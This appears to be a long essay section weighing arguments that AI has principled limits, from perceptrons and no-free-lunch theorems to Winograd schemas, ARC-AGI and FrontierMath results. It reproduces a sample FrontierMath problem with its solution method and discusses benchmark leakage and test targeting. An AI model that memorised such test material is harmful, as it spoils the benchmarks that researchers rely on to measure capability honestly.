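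The reply is stronger for some claims than for others. It doesn't defend the conclusions people drew from Marcus's examples about trophies and cookies, because GPT-3 answered those questions with only more training text and a larger network. It does little to defend LeCun's claim, since training a model to follow instructions doesn't teach it about tables. It is strongest for Kambhampati, who had said that language models could not plan "by themselves" and whose results changed sharply when OpenAI added reinforcement learning.

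Reinforcement learning may have brought out abilities that text prediction had already produced. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The models with reinforcement learning were much better on the first attempt. With many attempts per problem, the original models caught up and often solved more problems, which suggests that reinforcement learning mostly taught the models to choose good solutions they could already produce. Other researchers have found that longer training adds new abilities, so the question is unsettled.

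The additions also differ from those Marcus proposed. He wanted researchers to build in explicit models of objects, people and events. Developers instead had the models learn how to reason from practice, and added tools anyone could use, such as web search and a proof checker. His general claim that text prediction would need additions looks good, but his view of which additions it needed looks much weaker.

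Marcus has a better case about how far the results extend. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the new system could be a step towards general intelligence, or a clever use of Lean and artificial training data "with no generality whatsoever". Mathematics is unusually easy to check, like the games and proofs that AlphaZero's descendants mastered, so success there is weak evidence about tasks where nobody can score the answer. But language models already handled many tasks without such scores, including translation, summaries and everyday questions, before anyone trained them on proofs.

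Some of the optimists' claims were no easier to test. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2019 that perfect next-word prediction by a machine like GPT-2 would be equivalent to understanding. No model predicts perfectly, so nobody can check this. People who expected larger models and more text to be enough also have to explain GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025. Carlini judged it only slightly better than GPT-4 on nearly every benchmark, and the largest gains of that period came from reinforcement learning.

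## Arguments from principle

People who argue from principle start from how a kind of system works and conclude that no system of that kind will be general, whatever its size or training. They want a conclusion that outlasts any one model, whereas critics who point to a model's mistakes have to start again when the next model stops making them. Some of those who argue from principle have a mathematical proof, but it covers an idealised system, and they need a further argument to show that real systems are limited.

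### Perceptrons and "exclusive or"

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the *perceptron*, an early neural network. Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, worked out what such a machine can and cannot compute. A perceptron runs a set of simple tests on its input that each give 0 or 1. It multiplies each result by a weight, adds up the products and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold. Training changes the weights and the threshold but not the tests.

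If each test looks at a single input, no perceptron can compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and threshold $\theta$, the machine would have to satisfy all four of these conditions:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{inputs } 0,0 \text{ (no)}: &\quad 0 \le \theta \\
\text{inputs } 1,0 \text{ (yes)}: &\quad w_1 > \theta \\
\text{inputs } 0,1 \text{ (yes)}: &\quad w_2 > \theta \\
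\text{inputs } 1,1 \text{ (no)}: &\quad w_1 + w_2 \le \theta
\end{aligned}
$$

If both weights are greater than $\theta$, their sum is greater than $2\theta$. Since $\theta$ is not negative, the sum is also greater than $\theta$, which contradicts the last condition.

Minsky and Papert used the same reasoning to show that a perceptron whose tests each see a small patch of a drawing cannot determine whether the drawing is in one piece. They started with a long figure in two pieces. Changing either its left end or its right end joins the pieces, but changing both leaves it in two pieces. Each change on its own must therefore push the total over the threshold. A test at one end can't detect a change at the other, so both changes together push the total even higher, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as being in one piece. Larger patches can solve this, but on a grid of 100 by 100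 points, the perceptron needs tests that each cover many hundreds of points.

None of this applies to a network with an added middle layer. To compute "exclusive or", one middle unit can detect whether at least one input is 1 and another whether both are, and the output unit subtracts the second signal from the first. In 1969 researchers had no widely known way to train middle layers. Minsky and Papert wrote that they saw no reason why the perceptron's virtues should carry over to networks with many layers, and reported "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls this the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. Minsky and Papert were more cautious in the full passage, which the quotation site Quotewise reproduces. They called it an important research problem to confirm or reject their judgment, and allowed that somebody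 might discover a powerful theorem about training such networks.

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that *backpropagation* could train the middle layers. It works backwards from the output to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. Unlike a perceptron's training rule, which is guaranteed to find correct weights if any exist, backpropagation has no general guarantee of success. It usually finds weights that are good enough, though, and AlphaZero and today's language models all depend on it. The theorem about perceptrons still holds, but the guess about deeper networks was wrong.

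Another of the book's opinions has held up better. Minsky and Papert wrote that "significant learning at a significant rate presupposes some significant prior structure", and later theorems formalized a version of this idea.

### No free lunch

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved the best known of the *no-free-lunch theorems*. Suppose that a problem $f$ assigns a value to every point that a search could try, and that $a_1$ and $a_2$ are two search methods that never try the same point twice. If $d_m$ is the list of values a method has found after $m$ tries, then

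$$\sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_2)$$

Averaged over every possible problem, any two methods are equally likely to produce any given list of values, so neither finds good values faster. Wolpert had proved a similar result in 1996 for learning from examples.

An example with three boxes shows why. Each box is either empty or contains a coin, which makes eight possible arrangements. Someone who opens the boxes from left to right finds a coin on the first try in four arrangements, on the second in two and on the third in one, and the remaining arrangement has no coins. Someone who opens them from right to left gets the same counts. Now suppose the right-hand box always contains a coin. Someone who starts there always finds a coin on the first try, while someone who goes from left to right needs 1.75 tries on average. The theorem is still true, but half of the arrangements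 it averages over never occur.

Real problems are a far smaller and more orderly set than all possible problems. There are $2^{100}$ ways to answer 100 yes-or-no questions, but fewer than $2^{80}$ computer programs are shorter than 80 bits, so at most about one set of answers in a million comes from a program that short. Nearly all the rest are close to random noise. A learner that assumes there is a pattern does badly on the noise but well on problems that have one, such as grammar, physics and chess. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence gives simple environments more weight for a similar reason, so agents don't all score the same on it.

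Some experts have used the theorems to argue that all intelligence is specialised. Chollet did so in a 2017 essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines would rapidly improve themselves far beyond human ability. He wrote that human intelligence is specialised in the problem of being human. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* he concluded more modestly that anyone who measures generality must specify the range of tasks.

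LeCun went further in December 2025, when he called the idea of general intelligence "complete BS". Demis Hassabis replied publicly that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, as The Decoder reports. Hassabis accepted that the no-free-lunch theorem means any practical, finite system has to specialise to some degree, but he still considered brains "extremely general". He also compared brains to a Turing machine, a theoretical computer that can run any program given enough time and memory, and said that foundation models were approaching this kind of generality.

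LeCun answered that a brain can implement only a tiny fraction of the possible ways to classify the signals it receives. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, there are $2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}$ ways to sort the possible signals into two classes. A brain with $10^{14}$ connections, each described by 32 bits, can implement at most $2^{3.2 \times 10^{15}}$ of them. He added that a person with unlimited pens and paper could in principle run any program, but would be hopelessly inefficient at most of them. According to *AI titans Demis Hassabis, Yann LeCun clash over meaning of …*, he then said he mainly objected to using "general" to mean "human-level".

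LeCun's count is correct, but it applies to every physical machine, and nearly all the functions it counts are noise that nobody needs to compute. It gives no reason to expect a machine to be less general than a person. Since people are specialised too, it also doesn't support his claim in the same interview that language models would never reach human-level intelligence by "tokenizing the world". LeCun and Hassabis disagreed less about the systems of the time than about the word "general". In January, Fortune (2026) reported from Davos that Hassabis considered those systems "nowhere near" human-level AI.

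### Recombining known parts

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could not explain how people recombine ideas. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". A system of symbols and rules has this ability automatically, because the same rule combines the same parts in either order. A neural network, however, could learn to handle one sentence and fail at the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that a network either lacks the ability or has it because it implements a system of symbols, in which case the symbols explain the ability.

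If the argument is right, nothing guarantees that a network will recombine parts systematically. To establish a limit on real systems, one must also show that trained networks fail to do so, which takes experiments. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) describes the evidence from three decades of attempts as inconclusive.

Lake and Baroni designed a clean test called SCAN in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017). The network must translate 20,910 commands, built from 13 words, into sequences of actions. For example, "jump left" becomes a left turn and a jump. They tried 180 versions of the recurrent networks that were then standard for translation, which read a command word by word and then write the actions one by one.

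When Lake and Baroni chose the training commands at random, the best network got 99.8% of the new commands right. A network trained on only 4% of the commands got 93%. The results were very different when the test commands differed systematically from the training commands. Networks trained on sequences of up to 22 actions got at most 20.8% right when the commands required 24 to 48. In the hardest test, the networks saw "jump" only by itself but saw other verbs in every combination, such as "run twice". The best network got 1.2% of the new "jump" commands right, although a person who knows what "twice" means can jump twice straight away. When "turn left" took the place of "jump", the score was 90.3%, because the networks had already produced left turns for commands such as "walk left".

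Follow-up work supported the finding. In *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), networks also failed to combine familiar words in new ways. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that a different design, the convolutional network, did better but made unsystematic errors, which suggests it had not fully mastered any of the rules.

In 2023 Lake and Baroni showed that a standard network could learn to recombine parts if it was trained on tasks that required it. They gave 25 people 14 examples of an invented language, in which words such as "dax" stood for coloured circles and others for operations such as repeating a circle three times. The people then interpreted new phrases correctly about 81% of the time. The network, a small transformer, was trained on 100,000 similar puzzles, each with its own hidden grammar, so remembering what a word had meant in an earlier puzzle did not help. It then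 matched the human score, while GPT-4 scored 58% at best. A version of the same training reduced errors on SCAN's "jump" test to below 1%, but the network still failed on sequences longer than those in its training.

Large language models had already got around the length problem. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google used just 14 worked examples to show a relative of GPT-3 how to split a command into shorter ones and translate these in order. The model got 99.7% of SCAN's long sequences right, compared with 16% when it wrote out its reasoning without splitting the command first. People had supplied the idea of splitting, so this is weaker evidence than if a network had split commands without being shown how.

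The strong claim, that neural networks cannot recombine parts systematically, is therefore false. The weaker claim, that they don't do so reliably by default, held for the networks of 2018 and to some extent for GPT-4, whose planning collapsed when Kambhampati's group renamed the actions. Fodor and Pylyshyn's own thesis is harder to refute, because they could say that any network that succeeds has implemented a system of symbols. That would be a dispute about how to explain the ability, and it would not imply any limit on what networks can do.

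### The octopus on the telegraph line

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that language models cannot in principle learn meaning, because they train only on the form of language, the words themselves. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between language and something outside it, such as the things people talk about and what they intend to say.

Bender and Koller illustrated this with a story about two English speakers stranded on separate islands who message each other through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict how one of the people will reply. It then cuts the cable and takes that person's place. It manages small talk well, but then the other islander writes that an angry bear is chasing her and asks what to do with the few sticks she has.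 The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so Bender and Koller think it could not help her.

Bender and Koller's conclusion about meaning follows from their definition, so no experiment could refute it. With the bear example, they also predict that a system without meaning will eventually give useless answers. They tested GPT-2 on the islander's message and judged that none of its replies would have helped her survive. They also asked it to complete "Three plus five equals", and it gave wrong answers. They argued that this problem was beyond GPT-2 and "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only on text.

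GPT-3, which appeared the same year, was also a pure text predictor, and it could add much larger numbers than three and five. Chatbots since ChatGPT give someone attacked by a bear the standard advice, such as not to run. The octopus had heard only two people talking, who may never have mentioned bears, whereas a language model trains on text from millions of people, including safety leaflets and arithmetic lessons.

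Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, separates two claims that Bender and Koller treated as one. The first is that predicting text is different in kind from understanding language, which no test result could contradict. The second is that a model cannot learn enough about the world from text to write accurately about it, and GPT-3's arithmetic is evidence against this. Guerzhoy notes that Bender and Koller did not extend their argument to models that also learn from images, or from computer code together with its expected output. Most leading models now train on both, so the argument about pure language models no longer applies to them.

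### A fixed number of steps

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. Each layer of a transformer processes all the tokens at the same time, combining each token with information from the tokens before it. The number of layers is fixed, so every token gets the same number of rounds of computation. This looks like a serious limitation for problems that people solve step by step.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what researchers have proved about the problems transformers can solve. If a transformer writes no intermediate steps, and the precision of its numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, it can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve using *and*, *or*, *not* and majority-vote gates. A majority-vote gate is a simple perceptron,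 so the theorem puts such a transformer in the same class as perceptron networks with a fixed number of layers.

Turning this into a limit requires a problem outside TC⁰. *Let Me Think!* (2025) uses the problem of deciding whether two points in a network of links are connected, which is closely related to the one used in 1969 to show the perceptron's limits. The limit therefore depends on the assumption that this problem lies outside TC⁰, which most theorists believe but nobody has proved. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that TC⁰ might even contain every problem that computers can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

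The theorem also concerns inputs that grow without limit, but real models have a maximum input length. A model tracking five cups through a long series of shuffles could combine the shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Eighteen rounds are enough for 256,000 shuffles, which would fill the largest input that many models accept. A model with a hundred layers may therefore have enough depth for the task, if it learns this shortcut in training.

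Writing out the reasoning removes the premise altogether, because each token the model writes buys another pass through all the layers. How much this helps depends on how many steps the model writes for an input of length $n$:

| Steps written out | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None, or about $\log n$ | Nothing outside TC⁰ |
| About $n$ | Any task that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can do in one pass, such as tracking the cups, but nothing that takes more than about $n^2$ steps |
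| Any fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the problems that computers can solve in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything that any computer can compute |

Some of these results assume a simplified version of how tokens gather information. Researchers prove the strongest ones by showing how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. The model cannot store the tape, so it writes down each move instead. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, it adds up all the moves so far, looks for the last time the machine was there and reads what it wrote then.

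Experiments suggest that the extra computation matters in practice. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) notes that models improve when the prompt merely tells them to think step by step, and even when the worked examples contain incorrect reasoning. But Merrill and Sabharwal caution in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that their proofs that suitable weights exist do not show that training will find them. Researchers are also trying designs that repeat their layers to take extra steps without writing anything. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) compares this approach with written reasoning.

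The theorems support Carlini's point that the fixed number of steps limits only the computation for a single token. A very long chain of steps still costs money, though, and gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

### A proof that learning is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues say they have proved that creating a system with human-like or human-level cognition is *intractable*, meaning that the resources needed become impossible to supply as the problem gets larger. Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, called the pursuit of such systems "a fool's errand" (ScienceBlog's *Team claims human-level AI is impossible*).

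They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, with perfect data about which behaviours people show in which situations. She may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program $A$, no longer than some maximum size, such that

$$\Pr\left[A(s) \in B_s\right] \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n)$$

Here $s$ is a situation, $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, $B_s$ is the set of behaviours a person might show in $s$, and $n$ measures how complex the situations are. If people might do two of ten possible things, a program that picks at random succeeds 20% of the time, and Dr. Ingenia's program must do better by a margin $\epsilon(n)$. The margin may shrink as $n$ grows, but no faster than one divided by a fixed power of $n$. She needs only a small probability of finding such a program.

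The proof is by contradiction. If an efficient learning method could always do Dr. Ingenia's job, it could also solve another problem, in which someone supplies data and promises that either a short program predicts it perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than chance. Running the method on the data and testing whether the program it finds beats chance would show which is true. But Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable, so no efficient method can do her job. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that seems human in casual tests but is wrong in exponentially many situations.

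Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the gap in the proof. Dr. Ingenia's data are supposed to describe human behaviour, but the proof requires a method that works on *any* data that a computer can efficiently generate, including deliberately scrambled data. Because nothing in the mathematics refers to people, the same reasoning would show that no machine can learn to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, which machines have done well since 2012. It would also show that no machine can learn to tell bright images from dark ones.

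Human behaviour has a great deal of structure. For example, human chess players' moves nearly always obey the rules of chess. Researchers can build a learner to suit such structure, as they did with convolutional networks for images, and the no-free-lunch theorems don't rule this out. Van Rooij and colleagues proved that no efficient method can learn everything, which computer scientists already accepted in broad terms. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved machines can't learn human-level cognition, not that he has shown they can.

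One could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out almost any algorithm, so human behaviour includes cases as hard to learn as scrambled data. Guerzhoy replies that people have limited working memory and use pen and paper for complicated procedures. Learning may become much easier if the data include what they write down. Without those notes, the task becomes artificial, like predicting a coded message without the key.

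Some direct evidence also counts against applying the theorem to real data. Text is a record of human behaviour, and language models predict it far better than chance, which is all that Dr. Ingenia's standard requires. Van Rooij and colleagues have an answer, since they allow that learning may succeed in simple situations and fail in more complex ones. But they would then have to show that human behaviour becomes unlearnable in this way, which the theorem doesn't establish. Van Rooij and Guest still described AI systems as decoys in 2026.

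Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith's book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) makes a related argument that general AI is impossible because nobody can model the human brain and nervous system perfectly with mathematics. The philosopher and computer scientist Rapaport (2023) replied that they had shown this only for current mathematical techniques, and that a general AI might not need a perfect model. Similarly, aircraft designers did not have to copy birds exactly.

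### Theorems and their assumptions

Guerzhoy sorted a wide range of sceptical arguments by the kind of limit they involve. Some are about what any computer can compute, or compute in a reasonable time, and others are about what a network can represent. He found that many of them amount to claims about what a system can learn from a realistic amount of data. Such claims are hard to prove, because a proof would need an exact mathematical description of both human language and the data.

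The theorems in these disputes all still hold. A single-layer perceptron can't compute "exclusive or", no search method is best on average over all problems, and no efficient method can learn from arbitrary data. Critics and defenders disagree about whether the theorems' assumptions fit the systems people build. Those systems have many layers, work on structured problems, learn from data that people produced, and can write down their intermediate steps.

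## Tests built to mark a limit

Researchers can give a test to any system, whereas a theorem applies only to systems that fit its assumptions. Since 2011, several groups have built tests they expected existing methods to fail. They chose problems that people could solve but that seemed to need something the programs of the time lacked.

### Pronouns and common sense

In 2011 Hector Levesque of the University of Toronto proposed a test of common sense based on pronouns. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern described it fully in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), named after Terry Winograd, the creator of SHRDLU. Their first example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." The program must decide whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase. If "small" replaces "big", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase.

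The examiners pick one sentence of each pair at random, so a program that always chooses the object mentioned last scores 50%, the same as guessing. The makers rejected pairs that could be solved by word association, such as one about a racecar passing a school bus because it was going "fast", since texts often mention racecars and speed together. They called the test "Google-proof" and wrote that access to a large body of English text "would likely not help much".

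At first they seemed to be right. Six programs entered the only official contest, in 2016, and the best resolved 58% of the pronouns. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that most of the others contained only the knowledge needed for the published examples and did no better than chance on new ones. But in May 2019 Vid Kocijan and his colleagues scored 72.5% on the main set of 273 sentences, using a language model with further training on pronoun problems. In November another group reached 90.1% with a similar method, close to the human score of about 95%. Training on a large body of English text had helped both systems a great deal.

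Kocijan and colleagues, including two of the test's three makers, concluded that a program can solve Winograd schemas without common sense. The makers were wrong either way. If the schemas require common sense, language models had learned some of it from text. Otherwise, the test did not measure what its makers had said it would.

In February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter, who had decided by 1996 that chess didn't require thought, warned Davis that engineers would find clever tricks for this one type of sentence without making progress on understanding. The language researcher Ed Hovy also warned that a smart graduate student could probably solve the problem, which is roughly what happened. Hofstadter was right that the test would be beaten without settling the question of understanding, but wrong about the method, because the language models that beat it were also useful for many other tasks.

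Researchers found that simple word associations revealed the answers to 37 of the test's 273 sentences. A program that got those right and guessed the rest would score only about 57%, so this flaw can't explain a score of 90%. A more serious problem is that the sentences had been on the web for years. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues tightened the scoring and controlled for knowledge that could have leaked from the training text, and the models' scores fell significantly.

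### Chollet's grid puzzles

In 2019, Chollet published the first version of the test now called ARC-AGI, which he designed to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and get every square right. In one puzzle, the first grid has green lines on a black background, and the rule is to turn every area the lines completely enclose yellow. The puzzles assume only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry.

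Chollet wrote that, as far as he knew, no existing machine-learning technique could approach the test. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on a competition based on the test, reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the hidden puzzles. The best program in a 2020 contest solved about 20%, and the record was 55.5% by the end of the 2024 contest.

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that a preview of its o3 model had scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the competitions, later estimated that the higher score cost about $4,500 per puzzle, compared with about $5 to hire a person. A year later GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% for less than $12 per puzzle.

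Chollet called o3 a breakthrough but didn't consider it generally intelligent, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He said we would know general intelligence had arrived when nobody could create tasks that were easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. He also predicted that o3 might score below 30% on a new version of the test. In January 2025, ARC Prize (2025) said that "new ideas" were still needed.

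The foundation released that version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. Its puzzles more often combine several rules or make a rule depend on the context. At least two members of the public had solved each puzzle, but only two to ten people had tried each one, so a typical person might not be able to solve them all. Chollet's prediction was correct. The released version of o3 scored about 3%, and no system exceeded 5% in early 2025.

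Those scores soon rose. The consultancy IntuitionLabs lists GPT-5.2 Pro at 54.2% that December. The competition's entrants, who have to run their programs offline with limited computing power, improved later but just as fast. The best entry scored 24% in 2025. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed the 85% target a year later, led by Yi-Chia Chen with 91.25%.

### Games without instructions

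ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple video games that come without instructions. The player must work out what each action does, what the goal is and how to reach it. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people seeing the game for the first time. The foundation tested about 500 people to set this standard.

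The blogger ddxgz reports that the first results on ARC-AGI-3 were 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. By the summer, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the new model.

The difference came from the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test. With the Standard harness, the model can keep only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations. OpenAI had argued for such a set-up in its July 2026 article *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*. On one game where no leading model had got past the first level, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six once it could keep its reasoning.

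With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every level of reasoning effort, including none. With the Standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, takes this gap as a reason to discount the higher score. This goes too far, because the adapter adds no knowledge of the games and only lets the model remember its own thinking, as people who take the test can. The lack of that memory therefore seems to have been the main obstacle.

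The foundation itself predicted that on ARC-AGI-3, even an AI that solved a game would need far more actions than a person, so efficiency would still separate the two. But with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize now says that once a leading model has understood a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people. Chollet said progress had been twice as fast as he predicted and brought forward his forecast for general intelligence, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026).

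### Research mathematics with checkable answers

The research institute Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024 with hundreds of unpublished problems by professional mathematicians. A computer can check the answer to each problem, and guessing it is almost impossible. In one sample problem, the solver must find a polynomial $p$ of degree 19 for which the equation $p(x) = p(y)$ describes a curve made of at least three separate pieces, not all of them straight lines. A few more conditions leave only one polynomial, and the answer is its value at 19, a 25-digit number.

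The polynomial is the one that satisfies

$$p\!\left(t + \tfrac{1}{t}\right) = t^{19} + \tfrac{1}{t^{19}}$$

and its curve splits into one line and nine ellipse-like pieces. Mathematicians have known this family of polynomials since the 19th century. The difficult part is proving that no other polynomial qualifies, but the answer doesn't include the proof. Someone who simply tries well-known polynomials could therefore get full marks. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) raises a similar doubt about how far such tests measure mathematical reasoning.

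When FrontierMath launched, the best models solved less than 2% of its problems. After seeing a sample, the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Terence Tao expected such problems to resist AI for at least several years. Six weeks after the launch, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25%, but the released version solved only about 10% in Epoch AI's own test. In September 2025 the best model still solved just under 25%.

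Epoch AI had by then added Tier 4, a set of 50 harder problems that professors and postdocs wrote as short research projects. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) quotes the tier's description, which says some problems might remain "unsolved by AI for decades". The best models solved about 5% in July 2025. GPT-5 Pro solved 13% later that year, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38% in early 2026. A system designed to assist mathematicians reached 48% in May. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the tier. It also solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

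Tao's "several years" turned out to be less than two, even for problems that Epoch AI had designed to be harder than those he saw. Epoch AI's remark about decades was not strictly false, since it said only that some problems might last that long, but all of them were solved within 14 months.

### Whether the passes were genuine

Test questions can leak into training data, and critics had a particular reason to worry about FrontierMath because OpenAI had paid for it. In *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, Epoch AI says that OpenAI has all 290 problems in the first three tiers and solutions to 237 of them. It also has 28 of the 48 unpublished problems in Tier 4, with solutions. *Thinking Machines* (2025) reports that the arrangement became public only after o3's result, and that both organisations then said a verbal agreement prohibited OpenAI from training on the problems.

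Epoch AI could check for an unfair advantage by comparing scores on the problems OpenAI had with scores on those it didn't. On the first three tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems for which OpenAI had solutions and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, it solved 55% of the problems OpenAI had never seen and 25% of the rest. Neither difference was statistically significant. Leakage may have helped with some problems, but it can't explain the saturation. A model that had memorised everything OpenAI had but could solve nothing else would have scored at most 58% on the original Tier 4, far below Astra's 97.6%.

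Leakage may have mattered more in a different test from the same release. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. *GPT-6 Astra*, an article on the blog of the Italian software company noze, reports that the score fell to 39% on a version without known historical flaws. The new flaws may also have been harder, so leakage may not account for the whole drop.

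Developers can also target a single test. By July 2026, a system built for ARC-AGI-3 had solved all of the test's public games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Faisal mentions a network trained from scratch that scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard with 76 million adjustable values, about half as many as the smallest version of GPT-2. It did far better than any of the large commercial models of early 2025, although a network of this size could hardly do their other work. Chollet wrote in 2019 that a program with human-level results on his test could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. The small network scored well below that level, but its results suggest that a narrow system can make substantial progress toward it.

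Astra is a stronger case, because the same model also solved research problems and wrote software. Chollet's hidden test sets prevent a model from memorising the answers, but a developer can still train it on thousands of similar puzzles. Good results from one model on several unlike tests are therefore stronger evidence of generality than a specialised program's higher score on one of them.

### Whether the critics moved the goalposts

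When a system passes a test and the test's makers respond with a harder one, enthusiasts often accuse them of moving the goalposts. The accusation is fair if the makers had said that passing would settle the matter. Levesque and colleagues came close to saying so. They wanted a test for which, when people pass it, "we would say they were thinking". After language models passed, two of the three makers said that the test did not even measure common sense. They said this openly and gave reasons, but they were still retreating from their earlier claim.

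The accusation is weaker against the ARC Prize Foundation, which said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the test would not prove general intelligence. Chollet had also said in 2024 that the stopping point would come when people ran out of tasks that are easy for them but hard for AI. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether AI can invent new ideas. If ordinary people also find its tasks hard, it will not measure the gap Chollet described.

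On the day Astra was released, Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called its ARC result impressive but not proof of general intelligence, and expected it to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. This is consistent with what he has said for years. He also felt vindicated, because Astra wrote itself compact symbolic descriptions of each game. But Astra came up with this notation during play, while Marcus had called for symbolic models that researchers would build in.

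Enthusiasts can also shift the standard for general intelligence. OpenAI linked Astra's release to the start of an "AGI era", although the makers of the test Astra had just saturated said they were not claiming Astra was a general intelligence. Treating a perfect score on simple games with fixed rules as the arrival of general intelligence is another example of the first-step fallacy.

The tests' makers say that a test can still be useful when it no longer marks a limit. ARC Prize (2025) credits its puzzles with showing what the first reasoning models could do and how fast they were improving. It also says the competition led to several open-source methods in which a program repeatedly revises its own answer. Kocijan and colleagues point out that researchers adapted Winograd schemas to detect gender bias in translation software. These uses don't make the original predictions correct, and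 the tests' main value was in making those predictions testable.

### Time to saturation

The table counts a test as saturated when a system first scored at least 85%, the foundation's own target for ARC-AGI-2.

| Test | Launch | Early best score | First known score of 85% or more | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas | 2012 | 58% (2016; guessing gives 50%) | 90.1%, November 2019 | About 7½ years |
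| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | About 20% (2020) | 87.5%, December 2024 | 5 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Under 5% | 91.25%, December 2026 | 20 months at most |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | About 5% | 97.6%, September 2026 | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter | March 2026 | Under 1% | 99.9%, September 2026 | 5 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | March 2026 | Under 1% | Not yet; 81.2% in December 2026 | More than 8 months |

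The figure for ARC-AGI-2 is an upper limit because it comes from the offline competition. The blogger ddxgz says the test was almost saturated by the time its successor came out in March 2026.

AI systems have still only partly solved ARC-AGI-3. Claude Fable 5.2 holds the record of 81.2% with the Standard harness. The best entry in the offline competition scored 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. FrontierMath Erdős is much further from being solved. Astra solved 3% of its problems, which, unlike those in the other tests, no person had solved either.

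The five tests in the table are too few to show that every new test will fall within a year or two. Suppose that each test independently has the same chance $q$ of falling within some period. The chance that all $n$ fall is then $q^n$. For five tests this is about 5% even when $q$ is only 0.55, so five out of five would be weak evidence that nearly all such tests fall. The three versions of ARC-AGI also have the same makers and a similar purpose. If they count as one test, only three tests are left, and the chance that all three fall is about 5% even when $q$ is 0.37.

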